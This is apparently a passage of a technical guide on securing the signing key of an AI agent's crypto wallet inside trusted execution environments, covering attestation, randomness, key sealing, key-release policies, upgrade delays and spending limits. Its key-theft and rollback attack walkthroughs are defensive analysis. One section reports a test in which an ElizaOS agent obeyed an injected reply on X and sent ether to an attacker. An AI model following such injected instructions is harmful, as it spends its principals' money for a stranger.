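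The sandbox is better than measuring the tables because depositors don't have to judge the tables. They only have to confirm that the measured guest kernel includes the restriction. Privasys' *ACPI* (2026) is a proposed Linux patch that applies the same rule. A developer who builds a TDX image should check that its kernel has this patch or an equivalent. On Nitro, the developer can't mount the attack on the signer because AWS controls the hypervisor, and depositors already have to trust AWS.

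### Where the enclave gets its randomness

Once the enclave is running, the signer needs a private key that nobody can guess. Software can't create unpredictable numbers by itself, so Linux collects entropy, meaning data that outsiders can't predict, and uses it to seed a random number generator. An ordinary computer gets some of this entropy from the exact timing of disk and network activity, but a confidential virtual machine's host controls or can observe most of that activity.

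An operator who knew all the generator's inputs could run the same published code and get the same private key. Knowing most of them may be enough. If the operator knows everything except the microsecond at which the machine started, and knows the hour in which it started, there are 3.6 billion possible keys. A desktop computer could derive the address for each one and find the match for the wallet, probably within a day. The operator would then have the private key even though the original never left the enclave and every field of the attestation was accurate.

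The signer therefore needs at least one source of randomness that the operator can neither see nor control. Intel and AMD processors have an instruction called RDRAND that returns numbers from a hardware generator on the chip. Nitro enclaves can also read entropy from the Nitro Secure Module, a device that the hypervisor presents to the enclave. Graf (2023) added Linux support for this in *hwrng*, an Amazon contribution. The Linux kernel mixes the two sources, as Trail of Bits explains in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024). Adding a poor source doesn't weaken a good one, so an attacker would have to know the output of both to predict the result.

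The developer controls neither source of randomness, even as administrator of the parent instance. AWS does control the Secure Module, but depositors have to trust AWS anyway. The signer should use the operating system's generator and accept no seed from outside. A depositor can read the source code to confirm that it does both.

On TDX and SEV-SNP, the guest can't trust the host to supply entropy, so it depends more on the processor's RDRAND instruction. Until 2024, a confidential virtual machine could start even if RDRAND failed, and generate keys from inputs that the host knew. Donenfeld's *x86/coco* (2024) changed Linux to require 256 bits from RDRAND during startup and to halt the machine if it can't get them. The change went into Linux 6.9, according to Phoronix's *CoCo VMs On Linux Will Now Panic If RdRand Is Broken*.

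In the first version of the patch, Donenfeld argued that a host could make RDRAND fail by starving it of random data, because the host controls when the guest runs. The next version followed a recommendation from Intel and instead treated a failure as a sign of a broken processor. Either way, an operator who makes RDRAND fail at startup gets a machine that won't start, which is much better than one with a weak key.

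The startup check can detect an instruction that reports failure, but not one that reports success while returning predictable numbers. Outsiders can't detect this from the public key either, so depositors have to trust the chip maker on this point, as they do on the memory encryption. They can at least check that the measured kernel includes the 2024 change.

Some frameworks derive the key from other secrets instead of generating it at random. In ElizaOS, for example, the developer who deploys an agent is supposed to set a strong "secret salt" for its wallet as an extra input to the derivation. The salt may help protect the key from strangers, but the developer knows it, so only the other inputs can keep the key from the developer.

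### Putting the public key in the attestation

The signer now generates its key pair and requests an attestation from the platform that includes the public key. On TDX, a full Ethereum public key would fill all 64 bytes of report data, so it is better to use 32 bytes for a hash of the public key and the other 32 for a challenge, a value that nobody could have known much earlier. On Nitro, the public key fits in the user data field and the challenge goes in the nonce field. This leaves the separate public key field free for an encryption key, which other services can use to send secrets to the enclave.

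The challenge prevents someone from passing off an old attestation as new. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document*, which covers a related product with the same field, says a nonce lets a service confirm it is dealing with a live machine. Without a challenge, a developer whose signer stopped running months ago could keep showing the original document. The problem is worse on TDX because a quote has no timestamp.

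A depositor can check that the signer's attestation is current by sending it a random number and asking for a new attestation that includes the number. For an attestation that everyone can use, the developer could include the hash of a recent Ethereum block instead. Nobody could have known the hash before the block existed, so the attestation must be newer than the block. If the developer then records a hash of the attestation in an Ethereum transaction, anyone can also see the latest time at which the hardware could have signed it.

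The signer must never let a caller fill the part of the report data reserved for the key. If it had a function that returned a quote for any 64 bytes, the developer could generate a key on a laptop, hash its public key and ask the enclave for a quote containing that hash. Intel's signature would be valid and the measurement would match the published code, but the laptop would have a copy of the key. An honest developer might add such a function for testing and forget to remove it, so it is one of the first things to look for in the source.

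Before anyone deposits money, the developer should publish the attestation, source code, build instructions, expected measurements and full public key. The depositor is responsible for checking all of these, along with the certificates and firmware versions.

### Why an imported key doesn't qualify

IPTF's design for institutions allows a controlled import of an existing key into the enclave, for example from a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. It recommends importing or deriving the key from an outside source if the platform lacks good randomness. An institution moving its own funds may be comfortable with an imported key because it knows how it handled the key before the import.

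An attestation provides no evidence about where a key was before it entered the enclave, so the wallet's depositors can't tell from it whether someone kept a copy. Anyone with a copy made before the import can still sign, however good the code and hardware are.

Depositors also can't check a developer's claim that the import function went unused. A signer that can both generate and import keys has the same measurement whichever it did, and the hash of the public key doesn't reveal the key's origin. The program could record the origin in the attestation, but leaving out the import function is simpler and gives depositors less code to read.

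If the developer already has a wallet with assets in it, the signer should generate a new key and the developer should transfer the assets to the new address. This costs a transaction fee, and the developer has to update anything that refers to the old address. However, a key can move between two enclaves that both run approved code without anyone seeing it, depending on how the enclaves store and share keys.

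### What can happen after the attestation

A memory bug in the running signer can leak the key without changing the launch measurement, and a new attestation after the leak would look as good as the first. A fresh challenge shows that the enclave is still running but not what it has sent out since it started, so evidence against such a leak has to come from the source code.

A bug can also give away the key through valid signatures, without the attacker reading any memory. To sign a transaction with the standard Ethereum method, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k* and calculates

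*s* = (*z* + *r* · *d*) / *k*

Here *z* is a hash of the transaction, *d* is the private key, and *r* is a public number that depends only on *k*. The arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime number. If the signer ever uses the same *k* for two different transactions, *r* is the same in both, and anyone who sees the two signatures can work out

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂), and then *d* = (*s*₁ · *k* − *z*₁) / *r*

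Everything on the right-hand side of the first equation is public, so anyone watching the blockchain can calculate the result and use it to find the private key. The attestation remains valid even then. Good signing libraries avoid the problem by calculating *k* from the private key and the transaction, so different transactions get different values even if the random number generator fails. The wallet's signer should use one of these libraries instead of its own code.

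### TEE_HEE, an early case

In 2024, people from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport, a project at the Ethereum research company Flashbots, launched an agent called TEE_HEE. It ran on Intel TDX, posted on X every thirty minutes and had its own Ethereum wallet. They wanted to show that no human was secretly writing its posts or controlling its accounts.

According to Nous Research, the program generated the wallet's private key inside the enclave and never passed it to an outside service. The X account was harder because it needed an email address and password, which the developers had to create outside the enclave before handing them over.

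Unlike a private key, though, a password can be changed without losing the account. The program in the enclave ran a web browser and took over the accounts in order:

1. It asked the developers for the login details of an email account and checked that the account had no recovery options.
2. It generated a new email password and replaced the old one.
3. It logged in to X, set a new password there and changed the linked email address to the account it now controlled.
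4. It removed any linked phone number, connected apps and existing login sessions, so that the developers had no other way back in.
5. It obtained an access token, which let it post without using the browser.

The order matters because X can send a password reset to the linked email address. If the developers had kept access to the email account, they could have taken the X account back. The procedure dealt with this risk but still relied on X and the email provider, whose staff could presumably have reset a password without Intel's hardware being able to prevent it.

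Immediately after the password reset, the program requested a quote with the X account's name in the report data. Since the published code requested the quote only at that point, the quote was evidence that the enclave had taken over that particular account. It didn't cover the wallet, because the report data contained no hash of the wallet's public key. Checking the Ethereum address would have required other evidence, such as a post from the account stating it. This omission would be serious for a wallet that holds $250,000 of other people's money.

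The feature printed the account credentials to a log after seven days so that an administrator could recover the account or pass it to a new agent. Nous Research disclosed this, and it was a sensible precaution for an experiment on a single machine, but it meant that the claim of exclusive control over the X account held for only seven days. The attestation quote from the first day would still pass a check on the eighth, and only someone who had read the code or the announcement would know that the claim no longer held.

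The announcement also describes MRTD a little loosely, as a hash of the whole virtual machine image and its run-time parameters, while Intel defines it as covering the initial contents. TEE_HEE ran on dstack, the framework that Phala now documents as recording the application in RTMR3. If the agent was recorded that way, a reader who compared only MRTD would have checked the base system but not the agent. The announcement still has "TODO" where the locations of the quote and the container image should be, although it links to the code and a measurement at the end.

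The language model ran outside the enclave. TEE_HEE sent its requests to OpenRouter, which passes them to various models, and Nous Research says it trusted OpenRouter to do this faithfully. If OpenRouter had let a person type the replies, the attestation quote would have looked the same.

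## Storing the key and deciding which code may recover it

A crash, power cut or routine reboot erases the enclave's memory, including the only copy of the wallet's private key. IPTF warns that losing an enclave's protected state without a recovery plan can make its keys unusable.

The signer can avoid this by keeping an encrypted copy of the key on an ordinary disk. However, a program that recovers the key to sign payments decrypts the copy in the same way as one that recovers it to email it to the developer, so whoever decides which programs may decrypt the copy can get the key. Each extra way to recover the key reduces the risk of losing access to the money but increases the risk that someone copies the key. TEE_HEE's timed release, for example, protected against losing the accounts by showing a person the passwords.

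### Sealing the key to one processor

SGX has a built-in method called sealing. The enclave asks the processor for an encryption key, encrypts its secret with it and gives the result to the host to store. After a restart, the enclave asks for the same encryption key again. The processor doesn't store this key but recalculates it each time, roughly like this:

sealing key = KDF( processor secret, enclave identity, product number, security versions, attributes, random value )

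A key derivation function (KDF) computes a key that nobody can predict without knowing all the secret inputs. Its inputs include a processor secret that differs from chip to chip and that software can't read, the product number and security version that the developer assigns to the program, and the security version of the processor's microcode. The enclave's attributes are also an input, and they include the debug setting, so a debug copy of the program gets a different key. The enclave also picks a random value as an input and stores it next to the encrypted data.

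The enclave also selects which identity goes into the calculation. MRENCLAVE is a hash of the exact code, so changing one byte of the program changes the sealing key. MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key that verifies the developer's signature, which every SGX program needs before it can run. With MRSIGNER, any program that the developer signs under the same product number can get the sealing key, as long as its security version is at least as high as the one used to derive the key. The version rule stops an old, buggy release from reading a newer release's data, but it doesn't restrict the developer, who sets the version.

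Suppose the signer seals the wallet key under MRSIGNER. The developer could then steal it in four steps:

1. Write a version 2 that unseals the file and prints the key.
2. Sign it with the usual signing key.
3. Stop version 1 and run version 2 on the same machine for a few seconds.
4. Start version 1 again.

Depositors would notice a short outage at most. Version 1's quotes are accurate both before and after the theft, and the developer never has to request a quote for version 2. To rule out such a theft, depositors have to check version 1's source code to see which identity it seals to. This check matters because the standard sealing function in Intel's developer kit uses MRSIGNER by default.

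Sealing to MRENCLAVE prevents this theft, but an updated program then can't read the key unless version 1 has a function for passing it on. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) point out in *Dstack* that even an enclave with identical code can't decrypt the sealed file on another processor, so the depositors would lose everything if the original processor failed. They add that the processor's root secret can't change. If an attacker has extracted it, the chip remains unsafe even after its maker has fixed the flaw that exposed it.

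To survive a hardware failure, the signer could pass its key to copies of itself on other machines after checking their attestations. But any machine that passes the check could receive the key, including one in an attacker's lab, so the design needs a list of permitted machines as well as permitted code.

### Release by AWS KMS

Nitro enclaves have no sealing instruction and no disk, so the wallet's signer needs help from a key management service (KMS), which stores or derives keys and releases them only to enclaves whose attestation it accepts. AWS runs one. Each master key in it has a key policy, a document that lists who may use the key, for which operations and under what conditions. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes conditions that compare the PCRs in an attestation document with values in the policy. The wallet would use them as follows:

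1. The signer generates the wallet key and a temporary key pair for receiving secrets. It requests an attestation document that includes the temporary public key.
2. It sends the document to KMS with a request for a data key, an ordinary encryption key.
3. KMS checks the document's signature and compares its PCRs with the policy.
4. KMS generates the data key and returns two encrypted copies, one that only the temporary private key can open and one that only the master key, which stays inside KMS, can open.
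5. The signer opens its copy, encrypts the wallet key with the data key, and gives the parent instance the encrypted wallet key and the other copy of the data key to store.
6. After a restart, the signer makes a new temporary key pair, gets a new attestation document and sends KMS the stored copy of the data key. KMS checks the policy again, decrypts the data key and encrypts it for the new temporary key.

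The parent instance relays all these messages but has access only to encrypted data. If a request has no valid attestation document, it fails the condition and KMS refuses it.

The wallet's policy should require PCR0. One of AWS's sample policies checks only PCR1, which covers the kernel and startup process, so a different program on the same kernel would also pass. A condition on PCR8 alone has the same weakness as one on MRSIGNER. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a guide from a confidential-computing vendor, starts with a test policy in which PCR0 is all zeros, the value for an enclave in debug mode. It warns that debug enclaves should never get production secrets. A developer who forgot to remove the test statement could release the data key to any debug enclave on the account.

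The recovery path can also load a key that was created outside the TEE. According to *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, from the documentation of a small key-storage project called Containment Chamber, AWS doesn't support attestation conditions on the Encrypt operation. A developer with permission to use Encrypt could therefore create a data key and a wallet key on a laptop, encrypt the wallet key with the data key, and have KMS encrypt the data key. If the developer put both encrypted keys where the signer looks for its stored key, the signer would load a wallet key that the developer knows and could then attest to it. To prevent this, the signer's code should add a "newly generated" label to its attestation only in the run that creates the key, and depositors should use only an address whose attestation has that label.

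### Whether an account administrator can edit the policy

An administrator of the AWS account can normally edit the key policy by finding the key in the AWS console, opening the Policy tab and clicking Edit, as Anjuna's guide explains. In the running case, the developer is the administrator, so they can easily get the wallet key. They can replace the PCR0 value with that of a build that prints it, or delete the condition and decrypt the stored files on a laptop. Prowler, a cloud-security tool, has a check called *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced* that rates a missing condition as high severity because anyone with permission to decrypt can then use the KMS key.

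The administrator may not have to edit the policy, because AWS also offers grants, which add permissions to a key separately. A depositor would therefore need to see the list of grants as well as the policy, and the attestation document covers neither. With an ordinary key policy, the developer can get a copy of the wallet key however good the signer's code is, so the claim that no operator can do so is false.

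Containment Chamber's sample policy explicitly denies decryption without attestation. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides permissions from elsewhere, including grants, so it is a good defense against mistakes. But the administrator can still delete it. A company with several AWS accounts can also use a central account to forbid policy edits, though that account's administrator, who usually works for the same company, can lift the ban.

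A stronger option is a key policy that gives nobody permission to change it. KMS normally rejects such a policy to stop customers from locking themselves out, but the key's creator can switch off that check. Then even the account's root user can't edit the policy. The main remaining risk is AWS's support staff, who can help customers regain control of a locked key. The developer legitimately owns the account and could ask for this help, so depositors would be relying on AWS to refuse a request that looks routine.

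Alternatively, someone else, such as an auditor the depositors choose, can hold the master key in their own AWS account. The auditor then controls the policy, while the developer keeps the encrypted files. Neither can recover the wallet key without the other's help, although the auditor could make it unrecoverable by deleting the master key. This is better than a locked policy if the signer will need updates.

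Depositors also need evidence of the policy's contents. Before it creates the wallet key, the signer could fetch the policy and the list of grants from KMS over an encrypted connection and put a hash of both in its attestation. This evidence stays valid if the policy is locked and lets nobody create new grants. Otherwise, it shows only what the policy and grants were when the signer fetched them.

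### Release by dstack and a smart contract

dstack, the framework that TEE_HEE ran on, moves the release rule to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain whose code and records anyone can read. According to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*, the key release on a TDX machine works like this:

1. The confidential virtual machine starts and requests a quote that covers its compose hash, a hash of the application's full configuration.
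2. The KMS, which runs in its own TEEs, checks the quote against Intel's certificates.
3. The KMS reads the application's contract, called DstackApp, to see whether it allows this compose hash and this physical machine.
4. If it allows both, the KMS derives the application's keys and sends them over a connection secured by attestation.

The list of permitted machines can keep the keys off machines in an attacker's lab, but the contract's owner can also allow any machine.

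Zhou and colleagues describe the derivation. The KMS has one root key and calculates each application's keys from it with HKDF, a standard key derivation function:

application key = HKDF( root key, application ID, purpose )

The disk encryption key also depends on the virtual machine's ID. The formula for deriving keys doesn't include the code version, and the application ID stays the same after an update, according to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), a security review for Phala. An approved new version therefore gets the same keys as the old one.

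The wallet could generate a random key and store it on the encrypted disk, or it could use the derived signing key and store nothing. With a derived key, anyone who has the root key can calculate the wallet's private key, because the application ID is public. They can also calculate the derived keys of every other application that uses that KMS.

The KMS nodes can hold the root key in two ways. In the simpler version, the first node generates the key and gives a full copy to each new node after checking its attestation. The service can then survive as long as one node does, but an attacker who breaks into any node gets the whole key. The other version uses Shamir's secret sharing to split the key so that any *t* nodes can use it together, but *t* − 1 nodes learn nothing about it. Zhou and colleagues write that they rely on the TEE only to check which program a node runs, but the simpler version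 also relies on it to keep the root key secret on every node.

The owner of the DstackApp contract can change the list of approved code. The owner is initially the wallet that deployed the contract, which in the running case is the developer's wallet. Phala's servers can't add to the list, so an intruder there can't approve a new version of the signer.

A shared contract, KmsAuth, also lists approved operating system images. The operating system records the compose hash in RTMR3, so an altered image could record the approved signer's hash while running something else. Anyone who can add an image to the shared list and run it on a permitted machine could therefore bypass the application's own list. Phala says there is "no Phala-operated allowlist in the middle", but states on the same page that it operates KmsAuth. Developers can deploy their own KMS contract instead, but they then control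 both lists unless someone else administers the new contract.

The KMS also has to read the contract from the blockchain. Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* notes that a malicious RPC provider, a company that relays blockchain data, could make an unapproved program look approved by reporting false data. It recommends using several independent providers.

### What the audit of dstack found

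Two zkSecurity consultants reviewed parts of dstack between May 26 and June 13, 2025. They reported one high-severity finding, seven medium, four low and two informational.

An application's dstack configuration can include a pre-launch script, which runs before the application's containers. The script is part of the compose hash, so changing it changes RTMR3. But the KMS that starts by default when someone follows dstack's instructions for a test setup had no update policy and returned the original keys whatever the compose hash was.

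A malicious host could exploit this by adding a few lines to the script and restarting the machine. The hardware measures the change correctly, but the KMS ignores it and releases the long-term keys. The script then runs with full administrator rights, reads the keys and sends them over the network. This resembles the theft under MRSIGNER, except that the host doesn't need the developer's signing key.

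zkSecurity rated the finding medium and recommended that the default setup require a policy or give clear guidance. It also suggested restricting what the script can do. Phala responded by extending the documentation. A KMS that checks DstackApp would refuse the altered script, so the problem doesn't affect a correctly configured production system. It does mean that "runs on dstack" is not enough information for a depositor, who also has to check which KMS released the key and whether that KMS enforces the contract.

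| Other findings | Severity | Phala's response |
|---|---|---|
| The startup firmware used a configuration that trusts the host | High | Switched to the configuration that doesn't |
| Production images included a tool through which a host could run commands, if it managed to start it | Medium | Removed it |
| A host could make the machine copy its own memory into a staging folder during startup | Medium | Fixed the code |
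| A host could replace encrypted settings with its own | Medium | Extended the documentation and planned a launch token |
| A container tag could point to a different program later | Medium | Agreed to require image hashes in its production guidance |
| The quote checker ignored revoked certificates | Low | Added the check |

The launch token now exists, but Phala's *Documentation Baseline Report* (2026) states that Phala Cloud and the machine's operator can read it, so it doesn't stop the malicious host zkSecurity had in mind. The signer still has to check any settings it receives, unless none of them can affect security.

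The audit left out most of the KMS, which holds the root key. zkSecurity recommended separate audits of the KMS and of Phala's quote-checking library. Both storage and quote checking later turned out to have serious flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59054* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes how a host could give a dstack machine a specially prepared disk, so that the machine would write its secrets there under an encryption key the attacker knew. The attacker could have read a wallet key on that disk even if the KMS had released the correct disk key only to approved code. Dstack 0.5.4 fixed the flaw.

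Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) reports a critical flaw in the quote-checking library, which didn't verify the identity of the quoting enclave. A KMS that relied on the library might have accepted a quote from an unauthorized enclave and given keys to the wrong program. Phala fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A public release rule protects keys only if the software enforcing it works correctly, but this flaw doesn't make the contract design itself unsound.

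### Release by Oasis's own enclaves

Oasis is a blockchain whose Sapphire platform runs smart contracts inside TEEs. Its framework for agents, Runtime Offchain Logic (ROFL), makes key management part of the network itself. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer registers the agent on Sapphire with a policy that lists the measurements it may have.
2. An instance of the agent starts in a TEE and submits its attestation, which the network checks against the policy.
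3. The registered instance asks for a key by name. The network's key-manager enclaves derive it from a master secret, the agent's ID and the key's name, and return it encrypted.

An approved instance on another machine gets the same key, so the agent can recover it even if the original machine is gone. An administrator account can normally change the policy. This is the developer's account unless the developer transfers the role or gives it up.

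Oasis' *Decentralized Key Management* says that ROFL provides on-chain upgrade governance and a log of enclave invocations, but doesn't specify who must approve an upgrade. It also describes storing a key in a Sapphire contract's encrypted state. To sign, the contract fetches the key, then decrypts and uses it inside the enclave. Oasis says that nobody, including developers and node operators, can access such a key. That is true only if the contract has no function that reveals the key, nobody can replace the contract's code, and the nodes' hardware isn't compromised.

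According to the article, several nodes manage the keys collectively, with no single point of failure. This improves availability, but it makes the master secret harder to steal only if each node holds just part of it. If every key-manager enclave holds the whole secret, adding nodes gives an attacker more places to steal it from.

| Method | How the signer recovers the wallet key | Who can change the rule |
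|---|---|---|
| SGX sealing to MRENCLAVE | Same code on the same processor | Nobody, unless the code can pass the key on |
| SGX sealing to MRSIGNER | Any suitable program from the same developer, on the same processor | The developer |
| AWS KMS | KMS decrypts a stored data key if the PCRs match | Whoever can edit the key policy or add grants |
| dstack KMS | KMS derives the keys if the contracts allow the code and machine | The DstackApp owner, and whoever controls the shared KMS contract |
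| Oasis ROFL | The network's enclaves derive the key if the measurement matches the policy | The policy's administrator, plus whoever governs the network's own software |

### Who may approve the next version

The simplest rule is that nobody can approve a new version. The developer locks the AWS policy, or transfers the DstackApp to an address that nobody controls. Depositors then have to review only one program, once. But if that program has a bug, nobody can fix it, and the only remedy is to create a new wallet and move the money there. Fixed code therefore makes most sense for a very small signer.

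If one person can approve updates, fixes are quick, but that person can get the key at any time. A single administrator is the default on dstack, and Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* describes this setup as suitable for development and testing. For production, it recommends but does not require shared control and waiting periods, so depositors have to check the contract to see whether a particular wallet has them.

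Under shared control, several people must approve each update. Phala's *Multisig Governance* explains how to transfer a DstackApp to a Safe, a contract that acts only when enough of its owners have signed, for example three out of five. The old version keeps running while the owners decide. Mistyping the address during the transfer could make updates permanently impossible.

The approvers see only a hash, and Phala notes that the signing tool doesn't check whether the hash corresponds to anything meaningful. If three people approve whatever hash the developer sends them, the developer still effectively decides alone. At least one approver should therefore build the new version independently. Even careful approvers might conspire, and a vote among depositors could let the majority impose a version that the minority considers unsafe.

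A waiting period before a rule change gives people who disagree a chance to leave. A timelock is a contract that publishes a decision and blocks it from taking effect until a set time has passed. It has to cover every way of changing the rule. Phala lists contract functions for approving an operating system image, changing the administrator and replacing the contract's own code. If the developer could use any of these immediately, they could bypass the delay on approving new versions. A change that shortens the delay must also wait for the full current delay.

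For the $250,000 wallet, the best arrangement is probably to require approval from both the developer and an independent reviewer, plus a seven-day delay. The reviewer can stop a bad update, and the delay offers some protection if the reviewer is careless or dishonest.

### An upgrade with a seven-day delay

AWS KMS has no built-in waiting period for policy edits, so the developer needs another way to enforce the delay. Phala's documentation also covers Nitro enclaves, so the signer can stay in its Nitro enclave and get its key through dstack's KMS. The developer deploys a separate KMS contract and makes a seven-day timelock its administrator, with every proposal requiring the reviewer's signature. However, depositors then have to trust the KMS nodes' hardware and software as well as AWS.

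Suppose version 1.0 rejects some valid payments, and version 1.1 fixes this.

1. **Day 0.** The developer publishes the source code, build instructions and expected PCR0 of version 1.1. The reviewer builds it, gets the same PCR0 and signs. The proposal goes into the timelock, where anyone can see the hash and the earliest date on which it can take effect.
2. **Days 0 to 7.** Version 1.0 continues to sign payments. Depositors can repeat the build, read the changes and withdraw if they don't like them.
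3. **Day 7.** The timelock carries out the proposal, and the contract now lists version 1.1.
4. **The restart.** The developer stops version 1.0 and starts version 1.1, which sends its attestation to the KMS. The KMS checks the contract and derives the same key as before.
5. **Afterwards.** Version 1.1 publishes a new attestation with the new PCR0 and the same wallet address. The developer then proposes removing version 1.0 from the list.

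The signer allows only $5,000 of transfers a day, so at most $35,000, or 14% of the money, can leave during the delay from day 0 to day 7. Version 1.0 therefore needs an exception to the limit for withdrawals to addresses that depositors registered when they paid in. Without it, most depositors would have a week's warning but couldn't withdraw their money before the delay ended.

The developer could also switch the signer off for the week, since an enclave can't prevent its host from stopping it. Depositors can be sure of getting their money out only if they can withdraw it without the signer, for example from a smart contract that pays them back on request.

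The delay is a bigger problem if version 1.1 fixes a security flaw. Publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and version 1.0 has to keep running with that flaw for another seven days. Keeping the source code secret until day 7 would avoid this, but depositors couldn't check the new version during the wait. A reasonable compromise is to let the reviewer pause signing immediately but not approve new code. However, if depositors can withdraw only through the signer, they can't withdraw during a pause.

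After the update, a host could still restart version 1.0 to exploit its flaw, as long as the contract allows that version. Phala says that Phala Cloud has a command for returning a machine to an earlier revision. The reviewer should be able to remove a vulnerable version immediately once its replacement is running. Removing a version can't give anyone the key, but if it were the only approved version, the signer couldn't recover its key after the next restart until a new approval had gone through the full seven days.

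## Limiting what the key will sign

An approved program can still sign a payment that its owner didn't want. The agent's language model reads web pages, emails and messages from strangers, and any of these can contain instructions that the model then follows, which is called prompt injection. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes a test in which researchers had an ElizaOS agent answer replies on X. One reply asked it to transfer 0.001 ether to "my other account", and the agent sent the money to the attacker. According to the paper, defensive prompting is enough to stop an attack this simple, but not more elaborate ones.

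A TEE wouldn't have prevented this, and its attestation would have remained valid. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of the wrong person. Sambrook and Sovio argue in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) that moving a key into hardware changes the attacker's task from reading the key to persuading the agent to use it. Designers of the wallet's signer therefore have to assume that the agent may send it any request.

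### Working out what a signature allows

The signer shouldn't have a function that signs whatever bytes it receives, and IPTF warns against such interfaces. A transaction's hash doesn't reveal who gets the money, so a signer that receives only the hash can't check the transaction against its other rules. The signer should accept the whole transaction, decode it, check it, and calculate the hash itself.

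The signer must decode stablecoin transfers carefully, because the transaction's outer "to" field contains the address of the token's contract and its value field is zero. The real recipient and amount are in the data passed to the contract. The amount is in the token's smallest units. USDC, a dollar stablecoin, has six decimal places, so $5,000 is 5,000,000,000 units. A signer that assumed eighteen places, as ether has, would count that payment as a tiny fraction of a cent and never reach its limit.

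An Ethereum key can also sign messages that aren't transactions, and some of these move money. IPTF recommends keeping the two types strictly separate, using the EIP-155 standard for transactions and EIP-712 for structured messages. The safest default for this wallet is to sign only transactions.

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a message called a permit to show how a request can match a buyer's limits and still authorize more than the buyer agreed to. A buyer lets a shopping agent pay a coffee merchant up to 25 USDC by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit with the right merchant, amount, token, network and date. But the date only limits when someone can submit the permit. After that, the permit lets whoever controls the merchant's key send the buyer's 25 USDC to any address at any time.

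In one study, researchers generated 2,130 signed objects and ran almost 63,000 programs that tried to exploit them. Of these objects, 1,680 allowed a transfer outside the buyer's instructions, and 265 of those passed both a check of the displayed fields and expiry date and a check against a list of permitted addresses. The researchers' checker, Closure, works out every transfer that an object could lead to. It rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450, with a median time of at most 12 microseconds for each type of object. The researchers designed the faulty objects, so the results don't show how often real agents produce them. But because of how the contracts work, a safe object has to fix the recipient, cap the total and stop working by a set time.

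### Callers, recipients and amounts

For a wallet that only makes payments, the signer could run these checks in order:

1. The request has a valid signature from the agent key and a serial number that the signer hasn't seen before.
2. The transaction is for the expected network and stablecoin.
3. It calls the token's plain transfer function, not one that gives someone else permission to spend.
4. The recipient is on the approved list.
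5. The payment doesn't take today's total above $5,000.
6. The signer saves the new total, and only then returns the signature.

MetaMask also suggests limits on how often the agent can sign, a trial run of each transaction, and human approval for unusual ones. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, adds a minimum balance and a review of the first payment to any new recipient. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends keeping fixed limits as close to the wallet as possible and leaving judgments, such as whether a supplier is suitable, to other software. This keeps the signer's code short enough to review.

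Checking the caller stops other programs on the server from using the signer, but it doesn't stop a deceived agent, which has a valid agent key, or a developer who has a copy of that key. Alqithami suggests that a separate evaluator approve each transaction and that the signer check the evaluator's signed decision, but he warns that the most dangerous failures happen when the agent, evaluator and signer share credentials or a deployment environment. An evaluator on the developer's server would add little protection against the developer.

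The recipient list also needs protection. If the developer can add an address without anyone else's approval, they can add their own. Adding a recipient, like raising the limit, should require the reviewer's approval and the seven-day delay.

### Approving a payment before the agent reads the invoice

Even with these checks, a deceived agent can pay the wrong supplier on the list or overpay the right one. Sambrook and Sovio's solution is to record the intended action before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. They built it for signing files and software changes, and they keep the key in a hardware keystore, a device that signs without releasing its keys.

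The system has five layers. The first registers the agent, the second opens a short session tied to the user's original request, and the third applies fixed rules. In the fourth, a language model judges whether the action matches the request, and in the fifth, the hardware signs. One of the fixed rules compares the file's hash with one the operator registered beforehand. The agent can't call the function that registers hashes, so injected text can't make it change the approved hash.

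Across 144 trials with three models, the attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without these protections and never with them (95% confidence interval up to 2.6%). When the key was in the keystore but the other checks were off, the agent still signed a substituted file in 22.2% of the relevant trials. The hash comparison stopped all of these.

The language-model judge was much less reliable. When the user had named *contract.txt*, the judge blocked every attempt to substitute *appendix_b.txt* but none of 60 attempts to substitute *contract_v2_final_approved.txt*. It also increased the time per signature from about 10 milliseconds to about a second, and Sambrook and Sovio don't rely on it. If nobody has registered a hash, the system asks a person, which is safe as long as that person doesn't start approving everything out of habit.

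They suggest that the same method could work for payments, by fixing the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. That would suit regular bills, but a trading agent can't know its trades in advance. They also assume that the operating-system kernel isn't compromised, and they trust the operator to register the hashes. In the running case, the developer controls both the kernel and the registration, so the checks would have to move into the enclave, and someone else, such as the customer who owes the bill, would have to approve the payment.

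### Resetting the limit with an old file

The signer has to keep a record of how much it has spent today, even after a restart. If it stores the total in an encrypted file on the parent instance, the host can't read or edit the file but can replace it with an earlier copy, which is called a rollback attack. *Chimera* (2026) states that TEEs, including those based on virtual machines, still don't guarantee that a program resumes from its latest state.

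For the $250,000 wallet, the attack goes like this:

1. Just after midnight, the signer saves a total of $0, and the host copies the file.
2. The signer approves $5,000 of transfers and saves the new total.
3. The host stops the enclave, puts the midnight file back and restarts the signer. The KMS releases the key, because the code is approved.
4. The signer decrypts the file, reads a total of $0 and approves another $5,000.

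Five restores in a day give six allowances of $5,000, or $30,000 in total. In general, *n* restores allow (*n* + 1) × $5,000, so 49 restores are enough to empty the wallet. The host also needs someone to request the payments, but a developer with the agent key can do that.

*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the same attack on a program that limits password guesses. The researchers point out that the program can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash, because the restart also erases anything in memory that the program could have checked the file against.

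Some variants don't need an old copy. If the signer treats a missing file as a new wallet, the host can delete the file. If the KMS gives the key to two running copies of the signer, each can approve $5,000. If the signer returns a signature before saving the new total, the host can crash it in between. A remedy has to cover all of these cases, not only the stored file.

### Where to keep the spending total

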